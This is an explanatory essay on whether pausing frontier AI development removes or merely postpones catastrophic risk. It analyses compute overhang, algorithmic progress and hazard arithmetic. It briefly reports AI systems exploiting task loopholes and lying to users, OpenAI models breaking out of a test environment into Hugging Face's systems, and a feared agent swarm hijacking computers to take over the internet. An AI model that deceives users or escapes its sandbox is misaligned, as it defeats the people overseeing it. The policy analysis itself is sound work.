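# Whether a pause on frontier AI development removes risk or only postpones it

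## What is a pause, and when would it remove risk rather than postpone it?

A pause on frontier AI development is a halt, for a limited or open-ended time, to the development of AI systems more capable than the current best. People who call for one fear that more capable systems could cause a catastrophe. Most often they fear that humans could permanently lose control of AI, and sometimes that a malicious group could use it to make biological weapons or that a few people could use it to seize power. A pause would delay such systems, but it is less clear whether it would make a catastrophe less likely in the end. Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing in 2023. Everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but according to the essay *Pause For Thought*, they could not agree on what a pause was, whether one was possible, or whether it would make matters better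 or worse.

### How frontier models improve

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produce these models by training, an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of internal numbers. The main input is compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Developers have doubled the compute they use for training about every six months since the early 2010s. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes three uses that compete for a company's chips: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer.

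Models also improve through algorithmic progress, as researchers find methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the compute needed has historically fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes nine units of compute takes one unit two years later. Some advances come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress at once.

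Alignment is the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend. It is hard partly because a model's goals emerge from training rather than being written in by developers, and researchers can only partly interpret the trained model. Models have exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks.

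### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, while other AI development continued. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit, and developers would help policymakers set up regulators, track large pools of compute, settle liability for harm and fund safety research. The letter gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but no leading lab paused.

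By late 2025 some campaigners were asking for a pause that would last until certain conditions were met, rather than for a fixed period. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty for this kind of halt, which they expect might have to last for decades.

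Employees of frontier AI companies then made a more modest request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in late July that 1,386 of them have signed. It appeared shortly after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They want the option of a pause, so they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, arguing that no company or country will slow down alone under competitive pressure. They do not call for an immediate pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes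 Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause".

That break-in was one of two reasons Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave when he called for a slowdown on 12 September. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He uses "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable systems, not halting training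 or technical progress. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei also explained why he thinks a slowdown makes sense in 2026 but made little sense in 2023. The 2023 models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the failures researchers need to understand, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His argument counts against only part of the 2023 letter. Much of the work its signatories proposed for the six months was building regulators, audits and liability rules, and the models' weakness was no great obstacle to that.

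Other companies split over the proposal. Huamani (2026) collected their responses for the Associated Press in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed pacing and said progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but objected to letting a handful of companies control it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each lab has the incentive and ability to set its own safe pace, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, saw no need for new laws. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the commentator Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that a race for market share is dangerous but doubted that the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning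 the race and preparing to go public.

The two governments that matter most, the United States and China, showed little enthusiasm. TechRadar's news feature *Pacing The Frontier*, which shares its title with the staff statement, reported that President Trump refused to slow down because the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep that lead. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

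### What a pause stops

These proposals differ in how much they would stop, and whatever a pause leaves running can speed up development later.

A cap on the largest training runs is the narrowest kind of pause. It is fairly easy to check because these runs need thousands of expensive chips in one place. The 2023 letter asked for a cap at the level of GPT-4. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would set the cap in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. It would ban new runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. This limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models.

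A cap on the size of training runs still leaves researchers free to improve their methods. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run at the cap could achieve what would have taken a run 27 times as large at the start. Authorities could lower the cap each year to compensate, but they would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and eventually ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advances general AI capabilities, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think inspectors could enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

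Even a ban on both large training runs and capability research allows the stock of chips to grow. Under the draft treaty, authorities would locate existing chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a high-end Nvidia chip) outside monitored facilities, but factories would keep making chips. Scher and colleagues admit that a country that broke the agreement would already have the hardware, whereas if governments had dismantled the chips and the supply chain, it might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

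The widest halt also covers chip production. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, cite forecasts that AI compute will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, and propose a worldwide moratorium on producing more. Production of the most advanced chips depends on a few dozen large, fragile factories, so rival states could easily check for themselves whether the factories were idle. Barnett and colleagues think the moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades if it starts early enough, even without controls on existing chips or on research.

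It also matters who stops. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a leading company that uses up its own head start, a moratorium by one government, and an international prohibition. He notes that the first kind ends when a competitor catches up. The last can hold much longer, but with more risk that it becomes permanent or that some parties cheat. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. After that, the pause would no longer delay dangerous systems and would only change who builds them.

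### Postponing risk and removing it

Suppose every developer stops for a year and then resumes where it left off. The same systems arrive twelve months late, in the same order and at the same speed, with the same safeguards. Nothing goes wrong during the year, but nobody learns anything useful either. Each new system is then as dangerous as it would have been without the pause, so the risk has only been postponed. The probability of a catastrophe by the end of 2030 would still fall, because part of the danger would have moved into 2031, and a forecast for that fixed date would make the delay look like a reduction in risk.

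To see whether the total has changed, one has to add up the danger over the whole course of development. The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability P that the catastrophe happens at some point in the period is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is a constant, about 2.718. If the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year, H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P is about 11 percent. The result is a little below 12 percent because the hazard in each month counts only if the world has got through the months before it. A pause that merely postpones risk moves hazard to later months and leaves H as it was.

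In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk, which accrues with time spent in a given condition, from step risk, which comes from moving to a new one. The danger of an asteroid strike is a state risk because it is greater over ten years than over five. Gan applies the distinction to AI with the analogy of climbing a mountain, where each day at altitude and each stretch of the climb are both dangerous. A deployed model can act against its developers' intentions on any day it is in use, so each additional month of use adds state risk. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, carries a step risk that depends on how much more capable the model is, not on how long the advance took.

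The reference entry *state vs step risk* points out that there is no presumption for or against waiting when the risk is a pure step risk. Waiting helps only if the step is safer when developers finally take it. Meanwhile, the state risk from existing models continues. If those models pose any danger, a pause in which nothing improves therefore raises the total risk.

A pause can change the total risk in four ways. One is by adding to safety knowledge, which is the route Amodei relies on. In Gan's model, accumulated safety knowledge lowers the hazard of every later system, so a month of research keeps helping for as long as its findings apply to new models. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard. New institutions, such as regulators, auditors and treaties, can also lower it by restraining developers who would otherwise proceed carelessly. Bostrom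 warns that a pause may instead produce badly designed rules that add paperwork without reducing the real dangers.

Rapid progress after a pause can reduce both gains. If chips and methods keep improving during the pause, developers may advance very fast once it ends. The harm is that safety researchers then have fewer months to prepare between one level of capability and the next, and the world has less chance to learn from weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. In Gan's accounting, fast progress does not by itself add step risk, and it even shortens the time the world spends with each model. A sudden advance may also be more dangerous than the same advance in small steps, but that is an additional assumption.

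The fourth route is the danger we face while waiting. It includes the state risk of existing models and, on Bostrom's list, risks unrelated to AI that a more advanced AI might have helped to reduce. He also counts ordinary deaths, about 170,000 a day, some of which advanced medicine might prevent. Those deaths are a reason against delay, but they are not counted in the probability of an AI catastrophe.

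In the earlier example, suppose that existing models pose a hazard of 1 percent a month, an invented figure. A year's pause then adds 0.12 to H. It lowers the total only if the knowledge and institutions gained, after any loss to faster progress later, reduce the remaining hazard by more than 0.12. If the coming steps carry a cumulative hazard of 1.2, making them 10 percent safer would offset the added hazard, but if they carry only 0.2, they would have to become 60 percent safer.

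## Could growing computing power make AI advance faster after a pause?

A hardware overhang is the computing power that accumulates while governments forbid larger training runs, and that developers can use to train frontier models as soon as the ban ends. Opponents of a pause often argue that an overhang would make AI advance abruptly afterwards, and some add that the harm from this surge would outweigh the benefits of the pause.

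### How chips pile up behind a cap

Suppose governments cap training runs at the size of today's largest. Manufacturers keep selling chips, and companies install them to serve customers, run smaller experiments and do work unrelated to frontier models. Without the cap, developers would have used the growing stock of chips for a somewhat larger run, studied the resulting model and then started a still larger run. When governments lift the cap, a developer can skip those intermediate sizes and train on all the chips it has.

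If compute doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) during a pause of T months. Compute for the largest training runs has historically doubled every six months. At that pace, compute would grow fourfold during a one-year pause and 64-fold during a three-year pause, so the first big run after three years would cover six doublings in one step.

A company with four times as much compute after a year's pause as before it has only what it would have had by then without the pause. Extra chips alone can therefore make up at most the time lost to the pause. The worry is that developers would make it up very quickly, and that nobody would get to study the intermediate models.

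### An older idea with the same name

The phrase "hardware overhang" once had a different meaning. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a reference page on AI forecasting, defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. Owners could switch their chips to the new software, so many such systems would appear almost as soon as the first. If the software came while the hardware was still expensive, the first powerful systems would remain rare. This kind of overhang can occur without a pause if software lags behind hardware. It also concerns how many copies people can run, whereas in the pause argument the spare chips let developers train a more capable model.

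OpenAI used a version of this idea in 2023 as a reason to build advanced AI soon. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company said that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, would be better than a sudden one. According to a passage quoted in an online discussion of the statement, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, many people at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive early and then improve slowly. They expected an early arrival to make slow improvement more likely "due to less of a compute overhang".

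Readers in that discussion disagreed about what this meant. One, using something close to the older meaning of overhang, objected that if AGI came soon, developers would still have plenty of room to scale up, so the overhang at that moment would be large. Another, using the newer meaning, thought OpenAI was talking about deliberate delay. After ten years without AGI research, hardware might have improved so much that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop. A third asked why someone worried about an overhang would be raising money to manufacture more AI chips, as Altman later did. OpenAI also said in its statement that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. If chip production continued, such a limit would itself create an overhang.

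The argument became prominent in the 2023 pause debate. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose pointed out that most pause proposals did not cover hardware research, which she thought would be politically harder to stop because consumer electronics and many kinds of science use the same chips. If governments lifted a pause all at once, the accumulated hardware improvements would immediately make larger models cheaper to train. Belrose thought a gradual phase-out would help, but that developers would still gain access to compute faster than they would have without a pause. She also doubted that politicians would manage a careful phase-out. She believed that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps of this kind, so she judged that the harm from an imperfect pause would probably outweigh the benefit of the extra safety research.

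Matthew Barnett, another participant (not the Barnett behind the 2025 proposal to halt chip production), was more concerned about how the prospect of a jump would affect the decision to resume. Governments could foresee the jump, which would grow with every year of waiting, so they might keep extending a pause they had meant to be short. An overhang could therefore lead to a very long halt instead of a surge.

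### How large would the overhang be?

Belrose used a slow-growing measure, the computing power that a dollar buys, which doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty, but only about 15 percent more after the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute was then requesting. Belrose described her multiples as minimums, and they leave out the main reason for recent growth in computing power, which is that companies are buying far more chips.

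The research group Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's total stock tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has grown slightly faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024. The table shows how much each quantity would grow during a pause if these rates continued.

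| Quantity | Recent growth | Multiple after one year | Multiple after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | Doubling every 2.5 years | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Capacity of newly sold AI chips | 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 | 16 |
| World stock of AI compute | Threefold a year | 3 | 27 |
| Largest AI data centre | Doubling every 7 months | 3.3 | 35 |
| Largest training runs | Doubling every 6 months | 4 | 64 |

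The usual estimate of four times as much compute after a year is a little high, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips and cannot do so forever. Three times is a better estimate for the total stock of compute. The size of the largest data centre may matter more for the first big training run after a pause, because such runs need many chips in one place. But during a long pause, companies would have less reason to build giant data centres, since they can serve customers from smaller ones.

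A developer could also enlarge a training run without new chips. Final training runs, which produce the models a company releases, use a small part of developers' research compute. Epoch AI estimates that they account for 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers. By moving chips from experiments to one large run, a company could make that run several times bigger on the day a cap ended. Developers could already do this today but choose not to, presumably because they need the experiments to find out what is worth training.

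### What if AI systems do the research?

Many forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research, so that each generation helps to build a better one. They call the resulting burst of progress an intelligence explosion, which is software-driven if it comes from better methods rather than more chips. Both meanings of overhang then apply, because developers can use spare chips to run more AI researchers as well as to train larger models. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* illustrates this with a simple calculation of the explosion's maximum speed. If powerful AI is near, pausing improvements in software efficiency can raise that speed a lot, because developers can run more AI researchers from the start of the explosion.

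In July 2026, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought applied the argument to the most detailed slowdown plan so far. The plan is set out in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson summarises the deal as a pause on software progress from about 2030, just before an intelligence explosion, while the stock of chips keeps growing. The planners want the chips because adding compute is a comparatively safe way to make models more capable. A very large model can reason in text that people can read, whereas an equally capable smaller model may have to reason in internal numbers that people cannot read. Davidson accepts that this is a big advantage. He compares the chips to tall structures that a city builds out of dry wood to help it study a fire outside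 its gates.

Davidson's figures come from the plan's own assumptions. Compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (about fivefold) from 2030 to 2033, which multiplies it by roughly 100. It then grows at that rate for one more year and by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year for the next six, which multiplies it by about 100 again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold increases, the explosion would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as it would have been in 2030, and a year's progress would take two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, after four tenfold increases, the explosion would be 5^4 = 625 times as fast, which Davidson rounds to 600, and a year's progress would take less than a day.

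By the same rule, if compute grows by a factor of K during a pause, the speed-up afterwards is K^0.7, so ten times as much compute gives a speed-up of about five. A one-year pause that leaves three times as much compute would make a later intelligence explosion about 2.2 times as fast, and one that leaves four times as much would make it 2.6 times as fast. A year of rapid progress would then take about five months. The larger speed-ups require a long pause with heavy chip production throughout, which the AI 2040 plan proposes but most campaigners don't want.

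The number of AI researchers that chips could run may grow faster than raw compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, because memory and the links between chips also improved.

Davidson also worries that as chips spread during the 2030s, more companies and countries would have enough of them to start an intelligence explosion. A group that secretly broke the deal might reach superintelligence within a week, and anyone who feared this would be tempted to go first. The overhang could therefore cause the pause to collapse, as well as making AI advance faster afterwards. The AI 2040 plan is meant to prevent this by letting each side destroy the other's data centres, but Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat.

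#### Some research cannot be hurried

The most direct objection to the 600-fold figure is that extra chips do not shorten some steps in research. If an experiment takes a week and the next one depends on its result, a laboratory with 10,000 times the compute still has to wait a week. It can run thousands of experiments at once, but it cannot use their results until they finish.

Suppose an intelligence explosion would take a year at the 2030 level of compute, a fraction f of that year is such waiting, and more compute makes everything else s times as fast. The explosion then takes f + (1 − f)/s years. If a tenth of the year is waiting, speeding up the rest 25-fold cuts the total to about 50 days, and speeding it up 600-fold cuts the total to about 37 days. The second hundredfold increase in compute, between 2033 and 2040, would therefore save less than two weeks. If only a hundredth of the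 year is waiting, the totals are about 18 days and four days.

Nobody knows the right fraction. AI researchers could redesign their experiments to be shorter, and they can already speed up many training runs by spreading them over more chips. But to compress a year into a day, they would have to overcome nearly every bottleneck at once, with no time to check whether their workarounds succeeded. The estimate of a fivefold gain per tenfold increase may be reasonable for the first tenfold increase and much less reasonable for the fourth. The objection undermines the claim about days more than the general claim that progress would speed up. Even an explosion lasting 37 days would leave safety researchers and governments only about a tenth of the time they would otherwise have had.

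#### Who should worry about it

Davidson says the overhang adds little risk in the view of someone who is already very pessimistic. If an intelligence explosion is 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times as fast can add at most one percentage point. The added risk can be large for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent and thinks that, without the deal, a shortage of compute would prevent a software-driven explosion, because the deal might then cause the explosion it was meant to control.

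An invented example shows why the pessimist should accept a much higher chance of the deal collapsing than the optimist should. Suppose the optimist puts the risk at 10 percent without a deal, 2 percent if the deal holds and 30 percent if it collapses. The deal then lowers the total risk only if the chance of collapse is below 8/28, or about 29 percent. If the pessimist puts the same three risks at 90, 20 and 99 percent, the deal lowers the total risk as long as the chance of collapse is below 70/79, or about 89 percent. Davidson is still sympathetic to the overall plan, but he leans towards holding back chips first, rather than software.

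### Would companies keep buying chips?

All of these estimates assume that chip production continues regardless of the pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay from August 2023, disputes this. Developers need hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, including engineering tools and skilled people who work in one place, and the essay argues that a pause would reduce demand for all three. Chipmakers would spend less on research and new factories, investors would put less money into AI, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of these developments also have to happen in sequence, so developers might need almost as long to work through the missing steps after a pause as they would have needed without one. The essay concludes that capabilities would not quickly return to the level they would otherwise have reached, but it grants that a jump would be more likely if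 a pause held back one input while the others grew as usual.

The essay also cites the chip shortage of 2023 as strong evidence against a sudden jump, but it does not seem strong. The shortage does show that manufacturers were slow to expand even in a boom, and they might be slower still if their biggest customers stopped buying. But it also means that other buyers were waiting, and they would have taken the chips that frontier developers no longer needed.

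Critics of the essay also argued that running existing models and other uses of AI chips would keep demand high. Epoch AI's estimates support them, at least for a pause that stops only large training runs. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, openly available models, and systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social media. Frontier companies also use much of their own compute to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, a split of about 60 to 40.

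These numbers give a rough estimate of the demand a pause would remove. If the leading developers use half of all AI compute, devote 60 percent of it to research, and use between a tenth and a quarter of that research compute for final training runs, a ban on such runs would affect between 3 and 8 percent of the world's AI compute. This calculation mixes companies and years, so only its order of magnitude is reliable. A pause that also banned research on more capable models would affect up to about 30 percent.

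Other users would probably absorb much of the computing capacity freed by a pause. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of June 2026 that demand for language model output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. It had estimated in May that rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30 percent in the first months of the year.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar but smaller case from August 2026, when the company confined work on its Astra model to more secure systems after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers moved other models onto the free chips, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall, and the total in use for this kind of training hardly changed. The episode shows that existing hardware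 does not stand idle under a restriction. But OpenAI had already secured those chips, so we can't infer whether it would have ordered as many new ones if it had expected the restriction to last for years.

The essay's case is stronger on orders for new chips, which depend on what investors expect. Epoch AI estimated in May that investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year and already consumed most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. It saw no guarantee that rapid growth would continue after 2026, even without a pause. Once the leading developers have taken over most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling their own every year only if total investment more than doubled annually. The economy could support that only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth, and a pause would hold back the models that might do this.

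Slower investment would shrink the overhang a great deal over three years but much less over one. The stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two thirds of all that had been sold by the end of the year was sold that year. If a pause froze yearly sales at their 2025 level, the stock would still grow by two thirds in the first year. The next table compares this with continued tripling and applies the AI Futures Project's rule to both.

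| Length of pause | Chip sales | Growth in compute | Speed-up of a later intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | Keep growing | 3 times | 2.2 times |
| One year | Frozen | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| Three years | Keep growing | 27 times | 10 times |
| Three years | Frozen | 3 times | 2.2 times |

A fall in demand would therefore offer little protection during a short pause, because companies would still be installing chips they had already ordered and customers would still want more of the existing models. Over several years, it could remove most of the overhang. But even in the three-year case, compute would triple if chip sales stayed flat, and only a much deeper fall in production would prevent any build-up.

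### When does an overhang make a pause harmful?

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* says that people who mention overhang often don't specify whether they mean that it makes a pause less useful than it looks, because developers make up some of the delay, or that it makes a pause worse than doing nothing. The first claim requires only some catch-up after the pause. The essay argues that the second also requires that most progress in alignment come from studying models close to superhuman level, and that the catch-up be so fast that researchers know less about alignment when any given level of capability arrives than they would have without the pause.

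Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in 24 months without a pause, with models improving steadily until then. If developers pause now for 12 months and make up none of the lost time afterward, it arrives after 36 months, and safety researchers gain a year with today's models and lose nothing. If developers make up all of the lost time, it still arrives after 24 months, and researchers have exchanged 12 months of work with improving models for 12 months with today's. If developers make up half, it arrives after 30 months, and researchers gain 12 months with today's models but lose six with better ones.

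Let w be the value of a month's safety research on today's models, compared with a month's research while models are improving. If the pause lasts T months and the catch-up costs L months of the more valuable kind, the pause does harm on this count when

w × T < L

In the intermediate example, that happens only if w is below one half. With complete catch-up, it happens whenever w is below one. Belrose would set w very low because she expects alignment research to stagnate when researchers cannot test their ideas on stronger models. People who expect a lot from theory, or who think today's models already show the important failures, would set it much higher.

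Researchers would also lose much time only if the catch-up were faster than many people assume. Those who expect the most useful research to happen shortly before superintelligence usually think that stage will last a couple of years at most. If developers took equally long to use up the overhang, researchers would lose none of that time. The essay argues that the loss would be large only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most, which it considers unlikely. A period of months is easier to imagine now than in 2023, however, because AI systems do far more of the engineering work. A pause also protects the world completely for as long as it lasts if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during that time.

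Under the inequality, a very long pause is less likely to be harmful than a short one with the same loss, because L cannot exceed the length of the stage that the catch-up compresses. If Davidson's year-long explosion shrank almost to nothing after a ten-year pause, researchers would lose 12 months and gain 120, so the pause would be harmful only if w were below a tenth. But the inequality treats months as interchangeable, and a laboratory that notices a dangerous fault needs some minimum time to respond. An explosion that lasts days may not leave that time, however much research came before. The inequality also omits the chance that a growing overhang breaks the pause early, or makes possible an explosion that a shortage of compute would have prevented. Someone who thinks these possibilities likely can reasonably think that a pause with unchecked chip production is worse than no pause.

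## Would AI methods keep improving while frontier training is stopped?

Under a cap on the largest training runs, researchers could still look for methods that need less compute and test them in experiments below the cap. The best models that developers were still allowed to train would then improve during the pause. Methods that developers were not yet allowed to apply to frontier models would also accumulate, creating an "algorithmic overhang". How much methods would improve depends largely on whether better ones come from ever larger training runs, and researchers disagree about that.

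### How fast have methods improved?

Researchers measure the improvement from a new method by how much compute the old one would need to match it. If the old method needs three times as much, the new one has a compute-equivalent gain of three. Measuring improvement across the whole field is harder because developers usually adopt better methods and buy more compute at the same time.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, separated the two. They first combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one capability score per model. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta used the same methods at several sizes, so differences in score should come from compute alone. This gave them the relationship

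C = k ln F + b

where C is the capability score, F is the compute used in training, and b is the quality of the methods. They found that k was about 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds 0.39 points. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.30 points a year. Developers would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute to get the same improvement with the old methods.

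The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The two older Llama families imply a gain of four- or fivefold a year, and the newest implies twentyfold. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had usually overestimated how many were used. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips, since smaller groups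 may be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that this was true of only most of the year's models and that Anthropic's strongest ones probably used more operations.

If methods kept improving sixfold a year during a pause, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. If governments capped training runs at 10^26 operations, a run at the cap would be as effective after one year as a run six times larger is today, and after two years as effective as one 36 times larger.

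On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues use, the frontier has advanced by about 0.55 points a year. With compute held constant, better methods would supply about 0.30 of those points. A cap that froze only the size of training runs would therefore slow progress by a little less than half. The improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, about a year's progress at the usual rate, would take roughly two years.

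### Do better methods depend on larger training runs?

Some methods save the same share of compute in a training run of any size. Others are scale-dependent, saving a small share in small runs and a large share in large ones. If developers adopt a scale-dependent method and then keep enlarging their runs, their measured efficiency rises every year even if nobody discovers anything new. That part of the rise would stop under a cap on run size.

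*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) examined how much of past progress was of this kind. Earlier research had estimated that methods for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team took a small modern transformer, replaced its improved parts with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them combined, along with the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an earlier network design, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so their effects partly overlap.

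The team then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. They extrapolated to about 10^22 operations, which was typical of notable models in 2023 but far below the largest runs, and estimated a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributes about 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling, whose benefits both depend on scale, account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. In runs of 10^16 operations, the total might be only 20-fold.

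These numbers are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). Frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the key slope by 25 percent in either direction.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of these results to estimate progress with compute held constant. Between 2017 and 2025, methods became about 21,400 times as efficient if one counts the growth of training runs, doubling every seven months. With training runs held at 10^18 operations, methods became only 155 times as efficient, doubling every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the transformer. Forethought concludes that a cap on training runs would work better than its designers assumed, which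 weakens the case for also banning research.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 operations and assumes that methods improve threefold a year. The last column of the next table shows, for different rates of progress, how long it would take before a run at that limit could match a run of 10^26 operations that used today's methods.

| Progress in methods | Efficiency gain after one year | Efficiency gain after two years | Time for 10^24 operations to match 10^26 today |
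|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 13 months | 1.9 times | 3.6 times | 7.2 years |
| Threefold a year | 3 times | 9 times | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold a year | 6 times | 36 times | 2.6 years |
| Ninefold a year | 9 times | 81 times | 2.1 years |

#### Why the slowdown might be smaller

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks scale dependence distorts the recent figures much less. AI companies probably compare their new methods with last year's rather than with a design from 2012, so the comparison includes only one year's growth in compute.

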